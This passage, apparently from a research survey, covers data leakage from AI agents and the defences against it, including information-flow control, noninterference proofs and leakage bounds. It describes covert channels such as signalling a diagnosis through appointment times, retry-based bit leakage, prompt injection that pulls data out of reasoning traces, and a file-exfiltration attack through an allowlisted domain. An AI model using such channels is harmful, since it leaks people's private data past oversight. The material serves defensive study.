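| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
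| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

Theory of mind stopped most attacks but lowered Qwen's and Gemini's completion of harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points. Consensus stopped slightly fewer attacks and completed more harmless tasks than ordinary reasoning did. It still completed fewer than simpler defences that blocked few attacks. For example, Qwen completed 76.4% of harmless tasks when it had only the list of sensitive combinations. Even in the best result in the table, Gemini's 61.8%, the system failed on at least one question in 38% of pairs.

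The consensus defence also needs a shared record of everything the attacker has asked, which is a new internal channel. And it works only if the agents know the questions come from the same party. They may be unable to tell this from the requests alone, as Sun and colleagues proved for separate accounts.

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in 172,949 pairs of agents from their own runs, checking whether two agents could together work out a private field that neither had alone. They confirmed no cases. But the *AgentLeak* scenarios store each secret as a complete field, whereas Patil and colleagues deliberately split theirs. The result suggests that agents doing ordinary office tasks mostly leak by passing on what they were given, but it provides little evidence about an organisation whose records are already divided among several agents.

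The pieces can also come together without an attacker. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes harms in which every step is lawful but the whole chain carries personal information into a setting where it hurts someone. For example, the clinic might tell the transport firm that Anna needs help on the stairs. The firm then lists the help on the invoice it sends to her employer, which pays for the journey. A reviewer who saw any one of these steps alone could reasonably approve it.

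### Reasoning traces

Even a single agent can have an internal channel, because many models work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before answering. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gave open models a user's profile, told them to replace private data in the trace with placeholders, and asked whether to share a particular detail, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. Private data still appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. In most of the leaking traces examined, the model had written down the detail while deciding whether to share it.

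Increasing the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens on three models raised the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure by about 10 percentage points on average. It also raised the share of traces containing private data by about 12 points.

The reasoning trace does not always stay separate from the answer. On average, the models continued reasoning inside the answer in 5.6% of cases. In 24.7% of cases, a simple prompt injection extracted private details from the trace that the same kind of attack on the model's instructions had missed. Replacing private data in the trace before the model answered made the answers 3 percentage points more private on average, but the share of appropriate details that the models provided fell by 8 points.

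Newer open models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that in 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked in either the answer or the trace. The largest Gemma 4 model in the test exposed records in only 3% of replies. Telling models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Green and colleagues had earlier found that models mostly ignore instructions about the trace. In response, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes training models to follow instructions in both the trace and the answer.

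A trace discloses information only if someone else can read it. Many providers hide traces from users, but the providers can still read them, and an agent's software may save them in a log or pass them to another agent. In the smaller *AgentLeak* sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logs, which included its reasoning, contained private data in 85% of scenarios, compared with 74% for its requests to tools.

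### What isolation has to cover

The clinic could try to prevent all of this by giving each agent its own virtual machine and private memory and blocking messages between agents. This would close every channel that *AgentLeak* measured at scale except the final output, but the agents might still share other resources. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through shared infrastructure.

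Two agents are isolated only if nothing that one can change affects anything the other can observe. A shared file or log can break this condition, and so can a shared prompt cache, which one agent fills and another can detect from faster replies. Isolation therefore depends on everything the agents share, and inspecting each agent separately can't establish it.

Shared state can also carry information further than messages do. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's seven-agent hierarchy, some of the added agents could receive a private field only through an intermediary. In AutoGen, where agents had to repeat the field from message to message, it reached an added agent in 2.8% of the runs that needed an intermediary and 34.0% of the runs that did not. In LangGraph, where later agents can read earlier information from a shared state, the rates were 60.3% and 55.9%, respectively. The frameworks differ in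 other ways, but the results fit the idea that shared state removes the protection an intermediary would otherwise give.

The clinic could block direct messages between all 45 pairs in a team of ten agents, but a single calendar that all ten can read and edit would reconnect them. One agent could signal a diagnosis through its choice of appointment times, as in the earlier covert channel, and the other nine could read it. Giving each agent its own calendar would close this channel, but the agents would then double-book appointments because none could see which slots the others had taken.

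## Which containment properties can be proved for an agent?

A shared calendar that reconnects isolated agents is an example of what the computer scientist Butler Lampson called the confinement problem. In 1973 he asked how people could give private data to somebody else's program and be sure that it would not pass the data on. A tax program, for example, could keep a copy of a customer's figures, encode them in the bill, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. Total isolation would confine the program, but it would also stop it from calling other programs, and agents are useful largely because of the programs they call.

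### From labels to noninterference

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed labeling each piece of data and arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Information may move only to places with a label at least as strict as its own. With two levels, public and secret, anything calculated from a public value and a secret one is labeled secret.

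Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated in 1982 what such rules should achieve. Under noninterference, changing a secret does not change what a given observer can see. A language model can answer the same request in different ways, so agents need a version for random systems. For any two secrets s and s′, any public input p and anything o that the observer might see:

Pr[observer sees o | s, p] = Pr[observer sees o | s′, p]

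If this equation holds, the observer learns zero bits about the secret, a guarantee that a text filter cannot certify. The observation o must include every channel the observer can see. In the coin-flip example, each channel satisfies the equation on its own, but the two together do not.

Goguen and Meseguer also developed a way to prove noninterference one step at a time. If no single step lets the secret affect the observer's view, then no run made of those steps does either. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses this method to argue that an agent cannot change a protected system while an approved routine is running on it.

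### One value, from the database to a blocked email

Information-flow control tracks labels on data, using software between the model and its tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A secrecy label can list who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, only readers on both lists may read the result. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.

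In the clinic, the software would handle Anna Berg's medication as follows:

1. The database returns "levodopa" with a label that names Anna and the clinic's staff as its only readers.
2. The software adds the value to the assistant's context, which held nothing private until now, and gives the whole context the same list of readers.
3. The assistant drafts an email to the health desk. The model wrote the draft from the whole context, so the draft gets the context's label.
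4. Before sending the email, the software compares the recipient with the list. The health desk is not on it, so the software blocks the email.

The same check would have stopped the web search for levodopa, because the search company is not on the list either. It would have allowed an email to a nurse, whereas the mechanism that returned random empty replies had to treat the nurse and the employer alike. Because the software only compares lists, a persuasive request cannot change the result.

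Trust labels limit prompt injection in a similar way. Once the assistant has read a web page, its context is labeled untrusted, and the software can refuse consequential actions such as sending an email, even to Anna.

However, the software would also block an email that said only "Tuesday at 8:10". It cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the model, so it must assume they all did. One remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls but receives only a placeholder for the medication. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the real value and returns a result.

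Even this does not remove every restriction on the email. If the assistant chose 8:10 because Anna takes levodopa at seven, the time depends on her medication, and a careful system will label it as derived from medical data. The clinic would then have to authorise its release, which security researchers call declassification.

### What CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda track

CaMeL (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, has the planning model write a program from the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa and colleagues, labels each message, tool argument and result. It replaces a result with a placeholder only if reading the result would make the context's label more restrictive.

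*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also tracks the conditions under which each step runs.

| System | What its designers proved | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No theorem that its tracking catches every flow | Some branches that a program does not take, and the loop that restarts failed programs |
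| FIDES | Explicit secrecy, for a model that always gives the same reply to the same input | What the agent's choice of steps reveals, timing and message sizes |
| LLMbda | Noninterference for runs that finish | Whether a run finishes, timing, and tools outside the program |

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference. It requires that, for any fixed sequence of steps, secrets do not affect the output the observer sees from those steps. But the sequence itself may depend on a secret. If the assistant contacts the transport firm only about patients who have trouble with stairs, the request reveals that trouble even if its text is the same for every patient. This is an implicit flow, in which an action reveals the condition that led to it.

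Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a property weaker than full noninterference, which they argue would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

### A branch not taken

Implicit flows are hard to track because a secret can also affect what a program does not do. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, using a trick that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. Their example leaks whether a bank balance is above some threshold. A version for the clinic needs two variables, a and b, which both start out true and public:

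1. If Anna takes levodopa, set a to false.
2. If a is true, set b to false.
3. If b is true, email her employer.

| Step | If Anna takes levodopa | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a becomes false and secret | a stays true and public |
| 2 | The program skips the change, so b stays true and public | b becomes false and stays public |
| 3 | The employer gets an email | The employer gets nothing |

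The employer gets an email only if Anna takes levodopa, so the email reveals that she does, yet b was labeled public throughout. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, and the program skipped the change to b in step 2.

LLMbda closes this gap by preventing a step that depends on a secret from changing something public. If Anna takes levodopa, the interpreter stops the program at step 1. Otherwise the program finishes, so anyone who can see whether it finished still learns one bit.

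### One bit per attempt

Most flow-control systems accept this leak of one bit per run. It becomes serious if the agent can retry, because each attempt can test a different property of the secret.

CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop, which requests a new program from the planning model whenever one fails. The loop has no labels, so each attempt is treated as if it depended on no secret, even though the previous failure may have depended on one. One program could be written to fail if an account number is above 500 million, and the next could halve the remaining range. A nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values, so about 30 runs would reveal the whole number.

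CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planning model, but nobody has proved how much this helps. An attacker would also need the planning model to write such programs, and that model does not read untrusted data. The gap therefore matters more for a guarantee meant to cover every possible program than for an ordinary booking.

Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent, Randori, entirely in LLMbda, so its retry loop has labels too. This means one failed attempt that read an untrusted file would make every later attempt untrusted. To avoid this, Randori debugs its program with invented data and replies from simulated tools, and runs it on real data only once it works in those tests.

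### What the machine-checked proof covers

Garby and colleagues call their property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means that the property allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. Defining this for a random system takes some care, because stopping some runs changes the probabilities of all the results the observer sees.

Let μ(o) be the probability that a run finishes and shows the observer o when the secret is s, and let ν(o) be the same probability when the secret is s′. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs stop or never end. The property holds if there is a third set of probabilities, ω, such that:

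μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o, and the total of ω is at most 1

Suppose the health desk can see one of two appointment times:

| What the health desk sees | Probability if Anna takes levodopa | Probability if she does not | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 8:20 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Nothing, because the run stopped | 10% | 10% | Not counted |

The larger values add up to 100%, so the property holds, and the stopped runs could account for the whole difference between the columns. If no runs stopped and the probabilities were 65% and 35% in one case and 55% and 45% in the other, the larger values would add up to 110%, and the property would fail.

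The property also limits the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their differences. This distance is at most the average probability that a run does not finish. In the table, both figures are 10%. If an agent always finishes, the distance must be zero, and the property is then ordinary noninterference.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues imagine a version of the program that skips every calculation involving the secret and returns a blank instead. This version gives the same results whatever the secret is, and it is at least as likely as the real program to produce each result the observer might see. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

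The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes and runs during a task. It describes the same interpreter that calls the model, which removes the usual gap between a mathematical design and the software people run.

A related theorem covers endorsement, in which a program deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement can let an attacker influence the agent's actions, but the theorem guarantees that it cannot lower a secrecy label, whatever the attacker writes in the untrusted data.

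The proof assumes that the model's replies are random, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far. This assumption would fail if a provider carried information from one conversation to another. The proof also treats tools as parts of the program, but a real email leaves the system immediately and may arrive before the software stops the run. In 2008 Aslan Askarov and colleagues showed that a program can leak far more than one bit if its output is visible during the run. For example, it could send the numbers from 0000 upwards and get stuck when it reaches a patient's PIN.

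### What the banking tests add

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They paired each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. They also ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks.

| Agent and model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
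|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | On | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | On | 75.0% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Policy checks cut CaMeL's task completion rate nearly in half. Randori did better with its checks on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its programs can endorse untrusted data. When the researchers removed endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo. With only 16 tasks, all these rates have margins of error of around 20 percentage points.

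Both of Randori's failures occurred on a task that asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the user had told the agent to follow the file, labels could not block the attack without also blocking the task.

AgentDojo provides little evidence that flow checks improve security, because CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 attacks with its checks off. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the planning model's program never used the tool that the attack needed. The benchmark also tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent, not whether the agent's ordinary behaviour reveals a secret. The case for LLMbda therefore rests mainly on its theorem.

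### Label creep

As an agent reads more data, its context's label can become stricter but cannot loosen on its own. Researchers call this label creep. Suppose the assistant opens Anna's record, which she and the clinic's staff may read, and then the week's appointment file, which only staff may read. Only staff may read both, so the assistant can no longer email Anna her own appointment time.

Costa and colleagues measured a similar effect with trust labels. They ran GPT-4o on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, first in a basic agent and then in FIDES.

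| Tasks | Basic agent without checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack that broke the rules. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. Hiding data behind placeholders recovered some of the lost tasks in three of the four groups. FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often misused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

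FIDES can also let the quarantined model return a yes-or-no answer that the planning model may use. The rationale is that one bit gives an attacker little room for an instruction. This reasoning is stronger for preventing prompt injection than for protecting secrets, since one bit can reveal Anna's whole diagnosis. Determining how much such limits can help requires measurements in bits.

### Labels that last between sessions

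Flow control can protect an agent's memory only if the labels last as long as the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system that stores a label with every saved result. In a later session, the planning model receives a description of the result but not its contents. If the plan retrieves the result, it also retrieves the original label.

At the clinic, the note about Anna's levodopa would stay restricted to her and the staff no matter how many weeks passed. The planning model might receive only a description saying that a scheduling note exists. A plan to send the note's contents to the health desk would fail the check. But SPA assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, and the clinic wants to keep Anna's diagnosis from one of its callers. The description would therefore have to be safe for that caller to learn.

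SPA also checks the branches that a program does not take. Its planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, in a language simple enough for software to check every branch in advance. The software rejects the plan if any branch would break a rule, so the rejection does not depend on which branch the secret would have selected. A later tool failure can still reveal information because it causes SPA to end the request.

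On AgentDojo, the checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero but reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang then split the tasks into several requests so that the agent had to use its memory. On these split tasks, the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because many plans fed untrusted data into actions that required trusted data.

The security benefit in the memory test was too small to measure well. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the checks and 0.2% with them. The 0.2% includes two runs in which SPA had refused to carry out the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of instructions that wait in memory. The main text of their paper contains no noninterference theorem.

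*PerMIT* (2026) includes Lean-checked theorems about agent memory. They hold under stated deployment conditions and mainly concern integrity, meaning that untrusted entries cannot affect the protected model's reasoning.

### Recovering from a blocked action

A blocked agent may still have a safe way to finish its task. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that looks for one and offers it to the agent. APPA has four kinds of remedy:

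- The agent completes a missing step, such as recording Anna's consent where a rule requires it.
- A person or an approved program authorises one exact action. The approval covers that email with that wording and recipient, and does not carry over to the next one.
- Trusted software produces a safer version of the data, for example by removing medical details, or supplies a label that was missing.
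- A temporary copy of the conversation reads the restricted data and returns an answer in a fixed format. The software then discards the copy, so the main conversation's label need not change.

The temporary copy could read the whole appointment file and return one free slot, and the assistant could still email Anna. The fixed format limits what the copy can return but does not make the answer true or safe to share. A misled copy could choose the wrong slot, or one that signals a diagnosis. The clinic has to decide in advance how to label such answers.

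APPA checks each action before and after it happens. The early check matters for tools that read and send in one step. If the clinic had a tool that looked up a record and emailed it, software that checked only the current context would find nothing secret in it and allow the email. Before allowing or blocking the call, APPA adds the label of the data the tool is about to read.

In tests with three models, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Recovery accounted for much of the task completion. On a benchmark of office tasks that the researchers built, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies, and 35.0% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded when either feature was removed.

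APPA also did better than two versions of FIDES on most measures, but the researchers configured those versions themselves, and the FIDES policies lacked several rules that the office tasks tested. The 1,320 runs covered only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no email or other release breaks the rules without an approval for that exact action, even if an attacker controls everything in the model's prompt. They distinguish this guarantee from general noninterference. An approved email may still reveal a secret, but the system records who or what approved it.

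### Checking what an agent shares

FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, addresses a different problem, in which someone asks an agent for private information without injecting instructions. The agent may have been told to get consent before answering such requests, but it can fail to recognise them. In one attack, the attacker creates a shared page and invites the agent to fill in its section. In another, the attacker mixes true and false records and asks the agent to clean them up. The attacker can then identify the true records because the agent refuses to delete them.

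FlowSeal labels private records by their owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the model has detected a privacy problem. It reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% in the shared-page attack. Across all tests, between 0 and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

The paper includes a proof of a "no-write-down" property, which means that protected data can move to a less restricted place only through a controlled release. But a language model decides whether a proposed text discloses a protected record. The language model runs outside the attacker's conversation and the agent cannot bypass it, but the language model can still make mistakes. The threat model also excludes prompt injection and side channels such as encrypted traffic.

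### What the proofs take for granted

Every flow-control proof assumes that the data is labelled correctly. If the clinic marks the appointment file as public, the software will treat it as public. Labels that follow data from its source also do little against the mosaic effect. If an employer is allowed to read both its staff directory and a choir's website, anything an agent derives from the two keeps a label that lets the employer read it, including the name of the person who gave anonymous answers to a health survey.

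The rules must also describe what each tool actually does and who can see it. FIDES normally checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through such a reply, because displaying it loaded an image from another server. To stop a similar attack, developers would have to check replies too and list everyone who might receive data when the software displays a reply. FIDES also assumes that attackers cannot see the messages between the agent and its model, but the model's provider may be able to see them.

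None of these proofs covers timing. An agent can satisfy the property proved for it and still leak a patient's prescription, for example by taking 12 seconds longer to book an appointment when the patient takes levodopa.

Authorised releases have the same problem as text filters. A receptionist who approves an email to the health desk sees "Tuesday at 8:10" and has no reason to object. If a hidden instruction has made the assistant signal diagnoses through appointment times, the approved email discloses that Anna is a neurological patient. Flow control can ensure that nothing leaves without approval, but the receptionist can't tell what the email reveals without knowing how the assistant chose the time.

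## How far can leakage be limited where it cannot be ruled out?

A receptionist can't tell what "Tuesday at 8:10" reveals, but the clinic can count the times the assistant could have chosen. If there were 40 free slots, the choice carries at most 5.3 bits, whatever code a hidden instruction uses. This kind of limit comes from quantitative information flow, the study of how many bits a system reveals. Geoffrey Smith notes in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (2011) that researchers developed the field partly because practical systems can't avoid small leaks. For example, a login page that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else.

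### Why a small average can hide a large risk

Mutual information is an average over every secret and everything the observer might see. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) argues that this average can be a poor guide to an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Two programs can leak about the same number of bits on average but leave the attacker with very different chances.

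Suppose two programs handle random four-digit PINs. Program A prints the whole PIN if it ends in zero and prints nothing otherwise. Program B prints only whether the PIN is in the lowest, middle or highest third of the range.

| Program | Average leakage | Chance of guessing the PIN in one try |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.47 bits | 10% |
| B | 1.58 bits | 0.03% |

Program A leaks slightly less on average, but it makes an attacker more than 300 times as likely to guess the PIN, because it reveals the whole PIN for one customer in ten. The average hides this by spreading the leakage over all customers.

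Smith's alternative compares the attacker's chances directly:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(chance of a correct guess afterwards / chance before)

The chance starts at one in 10,000 for both programs. Program A multiplies it by 1,001, a leak of 10 bits, and program B multiplies it by 3, a leak of 1.6 bits.

This measure can also understate a leak. Suppose one patient in 200 has Parkinson's disease. Someone who always guesses "no" is right 99.5% of the time without any leak. If the assistant then discloses every diagnosis, that figure rises only to 100%, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.007 bits. The mutual information is 0.045 bits. For an observer who starts with these beliefs, a cap of 0.05 bits on either measure would permit full disclosure.

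In 2012 Mário Alvim and colleagues introduced g-leakage, which lets an analyst set how much each correct guess is worth to the observer. If identifying a patient who has the disease is worth 199 times as much as correctly ruling it out, full disclosure counts as one bit of leakage.

### Counting what an agent can send

The number of different things an observer might see limits how much the observer can learn. Let P(s) be the probability that the observer initially gives to secret s, and let P(o | s) be the probability of observation o when the secret is s. Before seeing anything, the observer guesses the likeliest secret. After seeing o, the observer guesses the secret with the largest value of P(s) × P(o | s). The overall chance of a correct guess is the sum of these largest values:

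chance afterwards = Σₒ maxₛ [P(s) × P(o | s)] ≤ Σₒ maxₛ P(s) = N × chance before

Here N is the number of possible observations, and the inequality holds because P(o | s) is never more than 1. The min-entropy leakage is therefore at most log₂ N. An agent that takes n actions with A choices for each can produce Aⁿ different sequences, so:

leakage ≤ log₂(Aⁿ) = n × log₂ A

The same limit applies to mutual information, and to g-leakage if no guess has a negative value.

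| What the observer sees | Choices | Maximum leakage |
|---|---|---|
| One of 40 appointment times | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| 20 calls, each to one of 8 fixed destinations | 8²⁰ | 60 bits |
| The same 20 calls, each after one of 10 distinguishable delays | 80²⁰ | 126 bits |
| One search query of 100 lower-case letters | 26¹⁰⁰ | 470 bits |

Sixty bits are enough for a nine-digit number, which holds about 30 bits, but far too few for a one-megabyte file, which can hold 8 million bits. Timing raises the total, as the third row shows. If the agent may skip a call and the observer would notice, skipping is a ninth choice. Leakage also adds up across sessions, so 30 sessions of 60 bits can carry 1,800 bits. At that rate, the one-megabyte file would take more than 130,000 sessions.

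This bound covers every code an attacker might invent, which measurements of a covert channel cannot do. It also covers channels that reveal something only in combination. In the coin-flip example, each channel has two possible values, so the pair has four combinations and can carry at most two bits. The pair actually reveals one bit, which is within the bound, and the bound holds without any estimate of how the channels depend on each other.

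A developer can use the bound to choose a limit. If an agent holds a random nine-digit number and may make three calls, each to one of eight fixed destinations, an attacker's chance of guessing the number rises at most 512-fold, from one in a billion to about one in two million. But if the secret is a yes-or-no diagnosis, even one choice between two appointment times is too much, because it can reveal the diagnosis.

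### Never giving the agent the secret

The safest way to protect a secret as small as a diagnosis is to take data minimisation to its limit and never give the agent the secret. If nothing the agent can reach depends on the secret, this gives noninterference, even for timing. Natanzi and Tang advise developers to put as few secrets in prompts as possible and to assume that attackers can recover any they include. As with unlearned facts, the protection fails if the agent can look up the secret or infer it.

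Anthropic applies the idea to credentials in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a user's own computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the original design, which ran the agent in a virtual machine and kept the user's credentials outside it. The virtual machine receives only a session token, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

The clinic could have a small, fixed program read Anna Berg's record and give the assistant a list of free slots. But if the program leaves out some slots because she takes levodopa, the shortened list can reveal her diagnosis. To avoid this, the program would have to offer every patient the same list and let them choose. The clinic could also send everyone the same leaflet about medicines and fasting tests, so the assistant would not need to search the web.

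The assistant would then be less helpful. Anna would have to read the leaflet and work out the right time herself, and the assistant could not warn her about a bad choice. Her choice might still hint at her medication, but she would be the one deciding to take that risk.

### Fixed menus in place of free text

When an agent has to send something out, a developer can replace free text with a fixed list of options. If the clinic's assistant may choose only from 100 standard searches, each search carries at most about 6.6 bits, compared with up to 470 for a query of 100 letters. This limit holds as long as software outside the model rejects any other search and nobody changes the list in response to private data.

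A menu limits how much information the assistant reveals, but not how sensitive that information is. If one of the 100 searches is about levodopa, choosing it discloses Anna's diagnosis. To avoid this, the clinic would need broader entries, such as "medicines before a blood test", and would have to run the same search for every patient. The assistant also couldn't ask a question that nobody had anticipated.

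An allowlist of websites is usually much less strict than a menu. The figure of 60 bits for 20 calls assumes that every request to a given destination is identical, but an ordinary web request can include a long address or an entire file. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork that exploited this weakness. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the firewall allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

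Anthropic concluded that approving a domain also approves every function available through it. Its fix was a program inside the virtual machine that rejects requests to Anthropic's service unless they carry the session's own token. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in network proxy checks the name of the requested host but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Users who want stricter rules can supply their own proxy.

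### What Lockdown Mode restricts

A provider can also switch off live connections instead of trying to recognise the harmful ones. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages in this mode, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A page's owner therefore learns nothing when ChatGPT opens the stored copy, whichever page it chooses.

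OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists other restrictions. The setting turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak attacked. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and fetching images from the web. Users may get old search results or none at all.

OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning software applies them whether or not an attack has fooled the model. But Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has separate settings where a developer can list approved domains and choose which types of web request to allow.

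Connected apps can also carry data out. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT make changes through an app unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result.

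OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop all data theft. It also warns that a hidden instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on egress applies the counting bound to data volume. If an agent can send at most one kilobyte in its lifetime, the content can carry at most about 8,000 bits, however the agent encodes it, though the timing may reveal more. A rate limit is weaker because the total amount the agent can send keeps growing while the connection stays open.

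Anthropic uses rate limits to protect its model weights. It called these controls preliminary when it announced them in May 2025, and explained that they rely on the size of the weights. A thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which gives security systems time to notice and block the transfer. If the weights fill two terabytes and the network allows one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days. At that rate, a one-kilobyte medical record like Anna's would take a thousandth of a second, so the limit would not protect it.

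The controls strictly limit how fast a theft can proceed, but stopping it depends on someone or something noticing it. In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described them as making large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevent it. The controls are part of a security programme that is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

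Disconnecting the computers from outside networks would give a stronger guarantee. In its May 2025 report on these protections, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on such air-gapped networks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how difficult this is for a company that also has to run its models for customers. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to test how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

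### Private retrieval with one budget

Some agents need to learn from many private records but not from any particular one. For example, the clinic's assistant might need to find out which questions patients usually ask before a fasting test. Differentially private retrieval lets it use the records while limiting how much any one of them can affect the answer.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method for answering a single question. In that method, the software finds relevant documents, splits them into groups and runs the model once on each group. The groups then vote on each token of the answer. If a noisy check finds enough support for the token the model would have written without any documents, the software uses that token. Otherwise, it chooses one by a noisy vote. Each document belongs to only one group, so it can change only one vote.

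Protecting each answer separately weakens the guarantee as questions accumulate, because an ε of 10 per answer adds up to 1,000 over 100 questions. Wu and colleagues instead gave each document its own privacy budget. The software draws on that budget only when the document's relevance to a question passes a threshold, and it stops using the document when the budget runs out. In the main tests, the budget allowed one use, so the total ε for a document stayed at 10 however many questions followed.

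At that budget, three small models usually answered 100 unrelated questions more accurately than they did without documents. Protecting each answer separately needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well. Wu and colleagues also measured what share of the retrieved documents were among the 50 most relevant. When the software set a private threshold for each question, the share was 92.6% on one set of unrelated questions and 94.6% on another, but 40.7% on linked questions that needed the same documents. Using an exact threshold instead of a noisy one raised this last figure only to 43.5%, so most of the loss probably came from retiring documents.

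This matters to a clinic, where many questions concern the same records. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) calculates how quickly documents become unavailable when each can be used only once. A document relevant to 1% of queries has an even chance of still being available after about 70 queries, but for one relevant to a quarter of queries, the figure is fewer than three. The software can reuse its earlier answers without using more of the budget, as Wu and colleagues suggest, much as RootGuard reuses its noisy values.

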